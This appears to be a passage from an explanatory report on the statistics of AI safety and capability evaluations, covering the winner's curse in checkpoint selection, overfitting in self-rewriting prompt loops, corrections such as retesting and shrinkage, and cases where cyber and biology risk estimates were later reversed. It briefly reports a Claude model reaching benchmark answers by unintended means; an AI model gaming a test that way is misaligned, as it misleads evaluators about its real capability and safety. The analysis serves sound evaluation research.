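The calculations so far treat the tested model as the only candidate for release. A developer usually saves many checkpoints during training and could release any of them. If it tests several for harmful answers and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate, that measurement will tend to understate the checkpoint's true rate, even if each test is unbiased. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize often wins the auction. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse.

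### Ten equally safe checkpoints

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, and each gives harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests. Testers send each checkpoint its own random sample of 200 requests. The expected count is six harmful answers per checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 2.4, or 1.2 percentage points. Some of the ten counts will be below six by luck, and the developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest count.

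The lowest count is at least k only if all ten counts are at least k. If X is the count for one checkpoint, the probability of this is P(X ≥ k)^10, and adding up these probabilities gives the average:

average lowest count = P(X ≥ 1)^10 + P(X ≥ 2)^10 + P(X ≥ 3)^10 + … ≈ 2.6

The selected checkpoint's score is therefore about 1.3% on average, less than half its true rate. In four out of five such comparisons, the selected checkpoint gives three or fewer harmful answers. Its true rate would lead testers to expect six or more, but that happens only about once in 350 comparisons.

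All ten checkpoints are equally safe, so the developer has not chosen badly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that picking the option with the best estimate can be sensible. The mistake is to use that estimate as a forecast.

The same thing happens when the checkpoints differ, for a reason that takes three steps:

1. The winner has the lowest score of all, so its score is no higher than the score of the truly safest checkpoint.
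2. The safest checkpoint's score equals its true rate on average, because its test is unbiased.
3. The safest checkpoint's true rate is no higher than the winner's true rate.

On average, the chosen checkpoint's measured failure rate is no higher than its true rate, and it is lower whenever chance could have changed which checkpoint was chosen.

### How the bias depends on candidates, noise and real differences

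If K candidates have the same true rate and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the bias is

bias = σ × c(K)

where c(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for 30. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's own illustration, which has three equal options and a noise of one, and so a bias of 0.85. For the ten checkpoints, the formula gives a bias of 1.9 points. The exact figure is 1.7, because small counts do not follow a normal distribution closely.

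The next table shows the average lowest score when every checkpoint has a true rate of 3%.

| Checkpoints | 200 prompts each | 800 prompts each | 3,200 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

The bias from picking the safest-looking checkpoint grows slowly with the number of candidates. Like sampling error, it halves only with four times as many prompts. If a developer tested 100 checkpoints with 200 prompts each, and every checkpoint had a true harmful-answer rate of 3%, there would be a one in five chance that at least one checkpoint gave no harmful answers. The rule of three would then give that checkpoint an upper bound of 1.5%, half its true rate.

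Testers often send every checkpoint the same prompts, which makes the errors correlated. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the selection bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), a reduction of about 29% when ρ is 0.5. The shared part of the error does not affect which checkpoint scores lowest, but it still distorts the scores. An unusually mild set of prompts, for example, lowers all ten, and comparing the checkpoints cannot reveal that.

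de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, worked out how the bias builds up as models answer a shared series of test items. The first quarter of the items produces half of the total bias, because the candidates are closest together early on. Suppose the developer picks the leader after 50 prompts and then sends the other 150 only to that checkpoint. If it reports the score on all 200, it keeps half the bias it would have had by choosing at the end. If it reports only the last 150, it keeps none.

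Real differences between candidates reduce the bias, since a checkpoint that is much safer than the rest will be chosen without luck. The reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced one column of their original results after a reader found an error in their simulation. The figures below are for three options whose true values are separated by equal gaps. "Disappointment" is the average amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate. Both the gap and the disappointment are in units of the noise, σ.

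| Gap between neighbouring true values | Disappointment, corrected | Disappointment, as first published | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

With 200 prompts and rates near 3%, a gap of one unit is 1.2 points. Three checkpoints with true rates of 1.8%, 3.0% and 4.2% are therefore one unit apart, and the winning score would be about 0.65 points too low. Anyone who used the original column would have expected less than half that bias.

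### Reusing a small test set many times

A developer that repeatedly changes its model and keeps each change that scores better is also selecting by score, possibly on the same test items every time. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions. The program scored them on a small selection set and replaced the current version if the best new one scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that were not used for selection.

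In their statistical model, each rewrite has a true effect, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Its measured effect is the true effect plus two errors. One error is common to all the rewrites in a round, because they face the same items and the same current version. The other belongs to each rewrite separately and has standard deviation e. The best of K rewrites then overstates its gain by an average of

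(1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × c(K), where h = s²/(s² + e²)

The formula omits the common error because it averages out to zero on fresh items. Suppose s is 3 points and there are four rewrites. With 16 items, e might be 5.6 points, within the range Hu and Tang observed, and the overstatement would be about 5 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

That is the bias before the program decides whether to accept the winner. Accepting only apparent improvements increases the bias when most changes are harmful, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. If a single rewrite does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise, its measured effect is unbiased before this selection, but when noise makes it look like an improvement, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

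The model predicted first-round results well on average. With 16 items, the measured gains from accepted changes were 9.1 points too high, and the model had predicted 9.0. It was less accurate in individual settings, missing by four points in one and six in another.

The bias was much larger over whole runs of up to 20 rounds. With 16 reused items, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Hu and Tang preregistered this part of the study and ran each setting eight times. The reduction in the gap from 16 to 256 items was not statistically significant in one of the four settings.

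They also tried three stricter rules for accepting a change, and compared the true gains with those from simply keeping whatever scored better:

- Requiring a statistically significant improvement gave up 7 and 12 points of real gain on one task, for the smaller and larger model respectively.
- Shrinking each measured gain with a prior from a pilot study, and accepting only if the result was positive, ended 2.1 points lower, with a standard error of 1.1.
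- Choosing the best rewrite on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2.

One possible reason is that the simple rule is already strict, because once a version with a lucky score is in place, later versions have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang did not isolate this mechanism. Their result concerns the quality of the final version, and a rule that fails to improve the choice could still come with an accurate estimate of that quality. A larger selection set improved the choice on question classification but not on grade-school mathematics.

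### Choosing a checkpoint or keeping the last one

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Chang, Zhang and Wu asked whether choosing among checkpoints beats keeping the last one. They took other developers' open models and trained them further on example answers. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The choice seemed to matter, because the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points in accuracy.

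In 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 validation questions beat using the last checkpoint by an average of 0.01 points on separate questions (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the majority of checkpoints gained 0.15 points, again with an interval that included zero. Choosing by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than using the last checkpoint. In a repeat on 12 new runs with common-sense questions, the first two rules gained about 0.1 points.

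These intervals do not rule out a small benefit. Choosing by accuracy helped in nine of the 19 configurations and hurt in ten. Increasing the validation data from 32 questions to about 300 improved the choice, raising accuracy on the separate questions by 0.32 points, but this gain is small compared with the visible spread of 3.5 points.

Chang and colleagues also measured how much a developer would overestimate its gain by reporting the same score it used to choose a checkpoint. They split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points higher on the other. They call the difference of 1.29 points, which is nearly all of the apparent gain, "same-item optimism".

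### Evidence from safety scores

Both studies measured how well models perform tasks. A direct test for safety would pick the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers and retest it on new requests. The safety studies described here measured how scores vary between checkpoints, which shows that the conditions for a winner's curse exist but not how large the effect is.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on ordinary instructions and saved 150 checkpoints. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They sent every checkpoint 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, checkpoints that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. If five checkpoints were equally safe, sampling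 error on 440 independent requests would typically still produce a spread of about 4.6 percentage points. Some of the nine-point spread may therefore be real, but the largest of many observed spreads tends to overstate the true difference. A developer who kept the 73% checkpoint should expect a higher rate on retesting.

Safety can also follow a pattern during training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small models for five passes through several datasets (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes and then fell, and the last checkpoint usually had the best task accuracy. Where safety follows such a pattern, differences between checkpoints are partly real, so the bias from picking the safest one is smaller than it would be with ten equally safe checkpoints.

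Their results also show that the choice of judge can produce a false winner. Some checkpoints trained on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Two judges with different definitions of a safe answer also led to different conclusions about the effect of training. If a checkpoint wins because a judge misreads its style, it will win again on new prompts with the same judge, so testers should have people, or a second judge, check a sample of the winner's answers.

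### Luck and training toward the test

The winning checkpoint can also score low because training has fitted it to the test. Selecting a checkpoint that scored low by luck doesn't change its behaviour, so its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind returns to the true value. But if a developer trains on prompts like those in the test, or keeps adjusting the model until its test score falls, the model does improve on that kind of prompt, though it may be no safer on other kinds.

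Luck and training toward the test need different checks. Suppose the winner scored 1.3% on the original prompts. If it scores 3% on fresh prompts from the same source, luck is a likely explanation. If it again scores 1.3% on those but 3% on requests with a different style or topic, the developer has probably trained toward the test, which a retest on fresh prompts from the same source would not reveal.

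A model that has memorised the exact test prompts is harder to recognise, because its score rises on fresh prompts, as does the score of a checkpoint that was picked through luck. The size of the rise helps tell them apart. In the worked example, luck among ten checkpoints explains a gap of about 1.7 points, so a gap of 10 points would need another explanation. Hu and Tang made a similar comparison for GEPA, a program that evolves instructions over many rounds. Where GEPA's scores were most inflated, the excess over its true gains was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the selection formula predicted. They note that GEPA had already used the same items to build its list of candidates, which the formula does not account for.

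In Hu and Tang's early runs, the model saw examples of its own failures drawn from the selection set, so it could learn from the test as well as be selected by it. In the registered study, they drew those examples from a separate pool, a precaution that developers could copy. The inflation of 13 to 20 points arose even though the model saw none of the selection items while writing its instructions.

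### Retesting the winner

The simplest correction is to retest the chosen checkpoint on items that played no part in the choice. The new score is unbiased regardless of how many checkpoints the developer compared or how much they differ. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 fresh items, at a tenth of the cost of the run. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

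An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so a retest needs enough prompts to be useful. In the example with a true rate of 3%, the standard error is 1.2 points with 200 fresh prompts and 0.5 with 1,000. The prompts also stop being a fresh test once a developer acts on the result. If the developer rejects the winning checkpoint after a bad retest and tries the runner-up on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection.

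Testers who cannot get new prompts can choose a checkpoint using half of the ones they have and test it on the other half, but this makes them more likely to choose the worse checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint has a true failure rate of 2% and another 4%, with 200 prompts for each. Under a formula in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), testers who use all the prompts to choose will pick the worse checkpoint about 12% of the time, and those who use half will do so 20% of the time. A compromise called cross-fitting uses each half in turn to choose a checkpoint, tests each choice on the other half, and averages the two results. But the two choices may be different checkpoints, in which case the average doesn't describe either one.

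Berman and colleagues compared this and other corrections in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were close, while the uncorrected score did well when one option was clearly better. Using all the data without correction was the best way to choose an option in all the experiments. A developer can therefore choose a checkpoint using all the uncorrected scores, then correct the estimate it publishes.

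A retest gives an unbiased estimate of the true rate for the checkpoint that the developer picked, which may not be the safest one. No unbiased estimator exists in general for the true rate of the safest checkpoint, as van Hasselt notes in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) for the equivalent problem of estimating a maximum. This limit seldom matters in practice, because a release decision concerns the checkpoint that users will get.

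### Shrinkage and adjusted intervals

Shrinking the winner's score toward the average of all the checkpoints also corrects it and needs no new data. Suppose true rates vary between checkpoints with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 point. In the beta-binomial version, this prior is worth 290 trials, so a score from 200 prompts gets a weight of 41%. The lowest of ten scores then averages 1.0%, and shrinkage raises it to 2.2%, which is also the winner's average true rate. The released model is therefore 0.8 points safer on average than a randomly chosen checkpoint, although its raw score averages 2.0 points below the mean.

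The developer has to estimate how much the true rates vary, which is hard to do well from a handful of checkpoints. Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can also overcorrect when one option is far better than the rest. This error is cautious, because it makes an unusually safe checkpoint look more harmful than it is.

Shrinkage toward the group average cannot remove an error that the whole group shares. Hu and Tang applied it to the accepted changes in 151 runs with 16 items. It removed most of the overstatement on average, but in individual settings the corrected gains were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. They measured the shared error directly using fresh items.

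A developer that wants a safe upper limit instead of a single estimate can widen the confidence interval to account for having picked the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers. In the worked example, an ordinary 95% upper bound falls below the true rate of 3% when a checkpoint gives at most one harmful answer. That happens 1.6% of the time for a given checkpoint but 15% of the time for the lowest of ten, which is three times the 5% failure rate a 95% bound allows.

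The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With ten checkpoints, each gets a 99.5% upper bound instead of a 95% one. If the selected checkpoint gave three harmful answers in 200, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers rises from 3.8% to 5.4%. In the worked example, the true rate exceeds the adjusted bound only 2.2% of the time.

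This is stricter than necessary when some checkpoints had no realistic chance of being picked. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces a "zoom correction" that focuses on candidates close to the winner. When one candidate is far ahead, the interval is almost the same as an ordinary one, and when all are close, it is about as wide as an interval that covers every candidate at once. The method also works when errors are correlated in unknown ways, as they are when checkpoints are tested on the same prompts. An alternative method, which calculates the winner's distribution given that it won, can produce extremely wide intervals when the top candidates are close.

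Like the earlier bounds on null results, these intervals do not allow for weak elicitation or for requests of a different kind.

### Whether a Bayesian needs a correction

Some statisticians argue that anyone who uses Bayes' rule can ignore how a checkpoint was selected. The posterior for a checkpoint already takes all the scores into account, including the fact that this checkpoint's score was the lowest. The posterior should therefore be the same whether the developer picked the checkpoint for its score or at random. Critics reply that a biased estimate is still biased, whatever the statistical philosophy of the person who reports it. The statistician Philip Dawid examined this conflict in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994).

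The example of ten equal checkpoints shows why both sides are partly right. The table gives the average estimate for the selected checkpoint, whose true rate is 3%, under different priors. None of the estimates includes an explicit correction for selection.

| Prior | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| None (the raw score) | 1.3% |
| Each checkpoint's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% | 1.8% |
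| Each rate is near 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 point | 2.3% |
| Each rate is near 1%, with the same prior sample size | 1.1% |
| All ten checkpoints have the same unknown rate | 3.0% |

Bayes' rule guarantees an unbiased estimate after selection only when the true rates vary as the prior describes. The winner's posterior mean then equals its true rate on average over many sets of checkpoints, as in the shrinkage example. A flat prior implies that the ten rates are scattered widely between 0% and 100%. If they were, the checkpoint with the lowest score would almost always be much safer than the others, and luck would hardly matter. The flat prior therefore makes almost no correction for luck.

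That assumption is implausible for checkpoints from one training run, because their true rates are probably close together. A prior that reflects this similarity pulls the winner's score strongly toward the checkpoints' average, so a Bayesian needs no separate correction for having picked the best score. A poor prior can make the estimate worse. For example, a forecast of 1% pulls the estimate even lower than the lucky raw score.

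A hierarchical model reduces this dependence by estimating the spread from the scores, but it requires all ten scores. An outside reader who sees only the selected checkpoint's 1.3% cannot estimate the spread and may not know that other checkpoints existed.

### Which checkpoint's score developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes tests of several checkpoints, which the company calls snapshots. Some had normal safety training, and others were "helpful-only" versions without it. Different snapshots did best in different areas, such as biology and cybersecurity. To assess dangerous capabilities, Anthropic gathered the scores from all the snapshots, an approach it described as conservative. The results printed in the card, however, come from the final, released model unless the text states otherwise.

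Taking the highest capability score from several snapshots tends to overestimate capability, a winner's curse that errs toward caution. Suppose six snapshots can each solve 30% of a set of security tasks, and testers give each snapshot 40 of them. The highest score will average about 39%. If the highest score is still below the developer's threshold, there is stronger evidence that the model is too. If it is above, the developer may add safeguards that the model does not need. The upward bias may partly offset weak elicitation, but only by coincidence, because its size depends on the number of snapshots and not on the quality of the testers' tools.

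Using the highest score can also distort a trend. If testers took the best of three snapshots for the old model and the best of 12 for the new one, the score would rise by almost six points with no change in ability. An evaluator who builds a prior from past scores should compare only final models or use the same number of snapshots each time.

Reporting the final model's score creates no selection bias if the developer chose that model for an unrelated reason, such as training having finished. If the developer chose it for its low rate of harmful answers and reports the rate from the same test, the reported rate will be too low. Reporting the highest rate among all the checkpoints would instead overstate the harm from the released model.

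The Sonnet 4.5 card reports that the final model gave harmless responses to 99.29% of harmful requests, up from 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4. It also reports that Anthropic now runs more of its safety evaluations throughout training, so that staff can follow trends and intervene before the final snapshot. That is a good reason to test during training, but it means some of the published scores may come from tests that influenced the training. To judge how far to trust such a score, a reader would need to know how many snapshots the developer compared, why it chose the final one, and whether anyone had used the same prompts before.

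## Early results that were later reversed

Evaluators sometimes retest a model, or test a later version of it, and get a very different score, even when nobody has selected a lucky checkpoint. How the new score bears on the first estimate depends on what changed between the two tests.

| What changed | What this implies about the first result |
|---|---|
| Elicitation, with the same model | It underestimated the model's ability |
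| The scoring rule | The first rule had a fault, or it answered a different question |
| The checkpoint | It may have been right for the version tested |
| The number or choice of tasks | It may have been unlucky, or true only of its own tasks |
| The outcome measured | Both results may be right |

Many real cases involve more than one of these changes.

### Better tools for the same model

The 5% score on buffer overflows, which later rose to 71% as mentioned in the first section, is a well-documented case of weak elicitation. Meta published the low score in 2024 with CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Meta concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

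Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Meta had given the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would trigger the flaw, without letting the model write out its reasoning or run the program. Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's procedure, then gave the models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, with up to 16 steps per attempt. A program checked each answer.

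| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta's own score for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.05. With tools, the model reached 1.00 after ten attempts. Critics of Meta's test often cite this rise from 5% to 100%. Most of the rise came from the tools, since 20 attempts with the old prompt reached only 0.20. Even 0.20 overstates how well the old prompt worked, because the scores include partial credit and every success with that prompt was partial. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with the old prompt to level off at about 0.50, however many attempts the model had.

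The elicitation gap also varied greatly between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. Smaller models struggle to combine several tool calls correctly. The prompt also held them back, because neither Meta's version nor the new one said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, and they expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An evaluator who measures the gap on an older, weaker model may therefore underestimate it for a new one that can use the same tools well.

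Meta's scores were far too low, but its practical conclusion may still have been right for those models. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models would have to improve substantially before they affected security researchers' daily work. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach directly, while much of real security research is working out where to look. The new scores removed Meta's evidence that the risk was low, but did not show that it was high.

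A limit on computing can also make a model look less capable than it is. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens described earlier. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. UK AISI kept the limit to compare models over time, and said that this understates what they can do. The lower score is a problem only if a reader takes it for the model's maximum.

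Other gaps are small. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of a Chinese open-weight model, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's custom prompt, which only asked for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level in a set format. CAISI also reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. Other evaluators could use this check to avoid mistaking a broken setup for a weak model.

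### Changed scoring rules

Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AI research tasks rose almost fivefold without any change to the model. The tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. Google used five of them because the other two require internet access. A score of 0 corresponds to a poor starting solution and 1 to a good solution written by a person.

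Google first reported an average of about 0.15. The updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and says Google recalculated the result using METR's methodology. Elsewhere, the card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, which fits the old figure.

METR's method gives the model a fixed amount of time in total, lets it divide that time into several runs, and counts the best run. A budget of 32 hours allows 16 runs of two hours. If the scores of single runs had an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.33, the best of 16 would average

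0.15 + 0.33 × 1.77 ≈ 0.73

where 1.77 is c(16) from the formula for the winner's curse. Here, though, the high score is not an illusion. A program that one run managed to speed up stays fast, and on most of these problems the model can see its own score and keep the best version.

Both figures can therefore be correct, because the average describes a typical run and the maximum describes what a patient user could get. For research automation the maximum is usually more relevant, since a developer can run many attempts and discard the failures. The typical run matters more to an attacker whose first failure would alert the target.

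The correction did not change Google's conclusion that the model was below its capability threshold. The company had set its warning level for this test above human performance because it considered short, self-contained problems especially easy for AI. Google also argued in the card that the model could not greatly speed up AI research because its median performance on RE-Bench was poor, but median performance is a poor guide to what a user could achieve by keeping only the best of many runs.

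Some scoring changes lower the estimate. CyberSecEval 2 has a second group of tests, in which the model must crash a program by corrupting its memory. With tools and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.60. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs contained a check that crashed on any unexpected character, which gave the models a much easier solution than the intended one. After they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.55 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.58, which reversed their ranking.

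Most corrections of this kind are probably much smaller. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, from 74.72% to 74.01% after an improved check for cheating found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Evaluators often exclude a model's failures when they blame them on a broken task or tool. METR warned in its guide to autonomy evaluations that wrongly excluding a failure makes the model look more capable than it is.

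*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's test result is a lower bound on capability, because someone with better tools or more computing power may get better results from the model. This is a good rule when the scoring is sound, but GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.76 was not a lower bound on its ability to find the intended flaws. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model achieved a high score, as well as whether inadequate tools caused a low one.

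### Two scores for one Claude model

It may be impossible to attribute a gap between two evaluators' results to a single cause. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model scored 0.24 on four RE-Bench problems in Anthropic's tests, and that its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 0.21. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that predecessor on the same problems.

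Anthropic described the difference between the two models as within the noise, and the 0.30 difference between the two evaluators was about ten times as large. That larger difference may not be due to elicitation alone. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because it had modified the problems and used different infrastructure. It hoped to reduce these differences in future.

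Several explanations are possible. METR may have had better tools or prompts. Some of the problems reward fast code, so different hardware could have affected the results. The two organisations may also have counted attempts differently, and in Google's case that alone made a difference of more than 0.5. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same model repeatedly and change one part of the setup each time.

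An evaluator should not yet combine METR's series with Anthropic's. A forecaster who compared METR's 0.51 with Anthropic's 0.24 for the next model would conclude that ability had roughly halved, but within Anthropic's series it had stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### A newer checkpoint

UK AISI tests AI models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network, and the attack requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment.

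In April 2026 UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so UK AISI warned readers not to infer that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

About a month later, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate, even without a new release.

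With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the change. A model with a constant 45% success rate would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, failing all of them was compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. A later result of three in ten is not much higher than that.

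Other tests make it unlikely that luck explains the whole change. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits known flaws. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 on this index. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

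The two checkpoints also explain much of a public dispute over whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5. Some of the critics who argued it was not were relying on tests of the early checkpoint. Others were comparing the April version with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show. The gap appeared later on harder benchmarks.

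The first estimate may well have been right about the checkpoint that UK AISI tested. It was still a poor guide to the risk, because Anthropic had given its partner companies the stronger version on 7 April. Readers of an early result need to know which version it describes and whether that version is in use.

A newer checkpoint often changes little. In May 2025 Google repeated some of its cybersecurity tests on a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version.

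Completing The Last Ones is no longer unusual. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), updated in August, reports that four publicly released closed models have done it, with the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to release with open weights, completed it once in ten attempts. An evaluator whose prior in March was that no model could complete this network would have had to abandon it within weeks.

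### Small sets of software flaws

Early results can also be too alarming. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known software flaws when given their public descriptions, and 7% without them. A year later, the best AI agent tested on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious flaws in web applications, exploited about 13%.

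Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two results, even though the first study had a smaller sample. Thirteen successes out of 15 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%, so even an unlucky sample of tasks from the same source should not produce 13%. The two studies tested different agents on different flaws and defined success differently. CVE-Bench, for example, counts an exploit only if it achieves one of eight specified results.

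GPT-4's 87% was therefore accurate for the 15 flaws tested, but it was a mistake to treat it as the rate for known flaws in general. A confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because it is calculated as if the tested flaws were a random sample of the ones that matter. The evaluator needs to allow for an error that all the trials share, as described in the earlier section on averaging.

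The lower figure is now out of date as well. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to UK AISI / CAISI, the most capable models could exploit an average of 20 of them to run code of their own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome. Kimi K3 did not do this with any of them. These flaws are not comparable with either earlier set, but the results show that a concern that has faded can return with the next generation of models.

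A model can also do worse on other tasks than its developer's claims suggest. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on a private benchmark that involves rewriting software in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on a public benchmark of software repairs, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. One possible reason is that public test problems can end up in a model's training data.

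### Different outcomes

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI examined the two abilities separately and found strong evidence for a leap only in exploitation.

At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

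The code library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. The model reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that it probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The evidence therefore weakened the concern about the model's ability to find flaws, but not about its ability to exploit them.

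The best-known early reassurance in biology came from RAND, an American research organisation. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) describes an exercise in which about a dozen small teams planned an attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been significant, so the result was weak evidence that the models gave no help.

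In 2025 another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reached a much more alarming conclusion. It examined whether newer models could guide a person through technical steps, rather than repeating the earlier exercise, and argued that previous assessments had overrated the protection provided by the need for hands-on skill. Its conclusion is compatible with the earlier result because both the models and the question had changed.

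Anthropic's planning trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a closer comparison. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the group with AI used a version of the model without safeguards. Outside participants scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it.

That is an uplift of about 2.1 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The trials suggest that models had become more useful for planning since RAND's exercise, but the graders, time limits and safeguards also differed. Neither study measured whether people can do the laboratory work, which the next section covers.

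### What these cases can and cannot support

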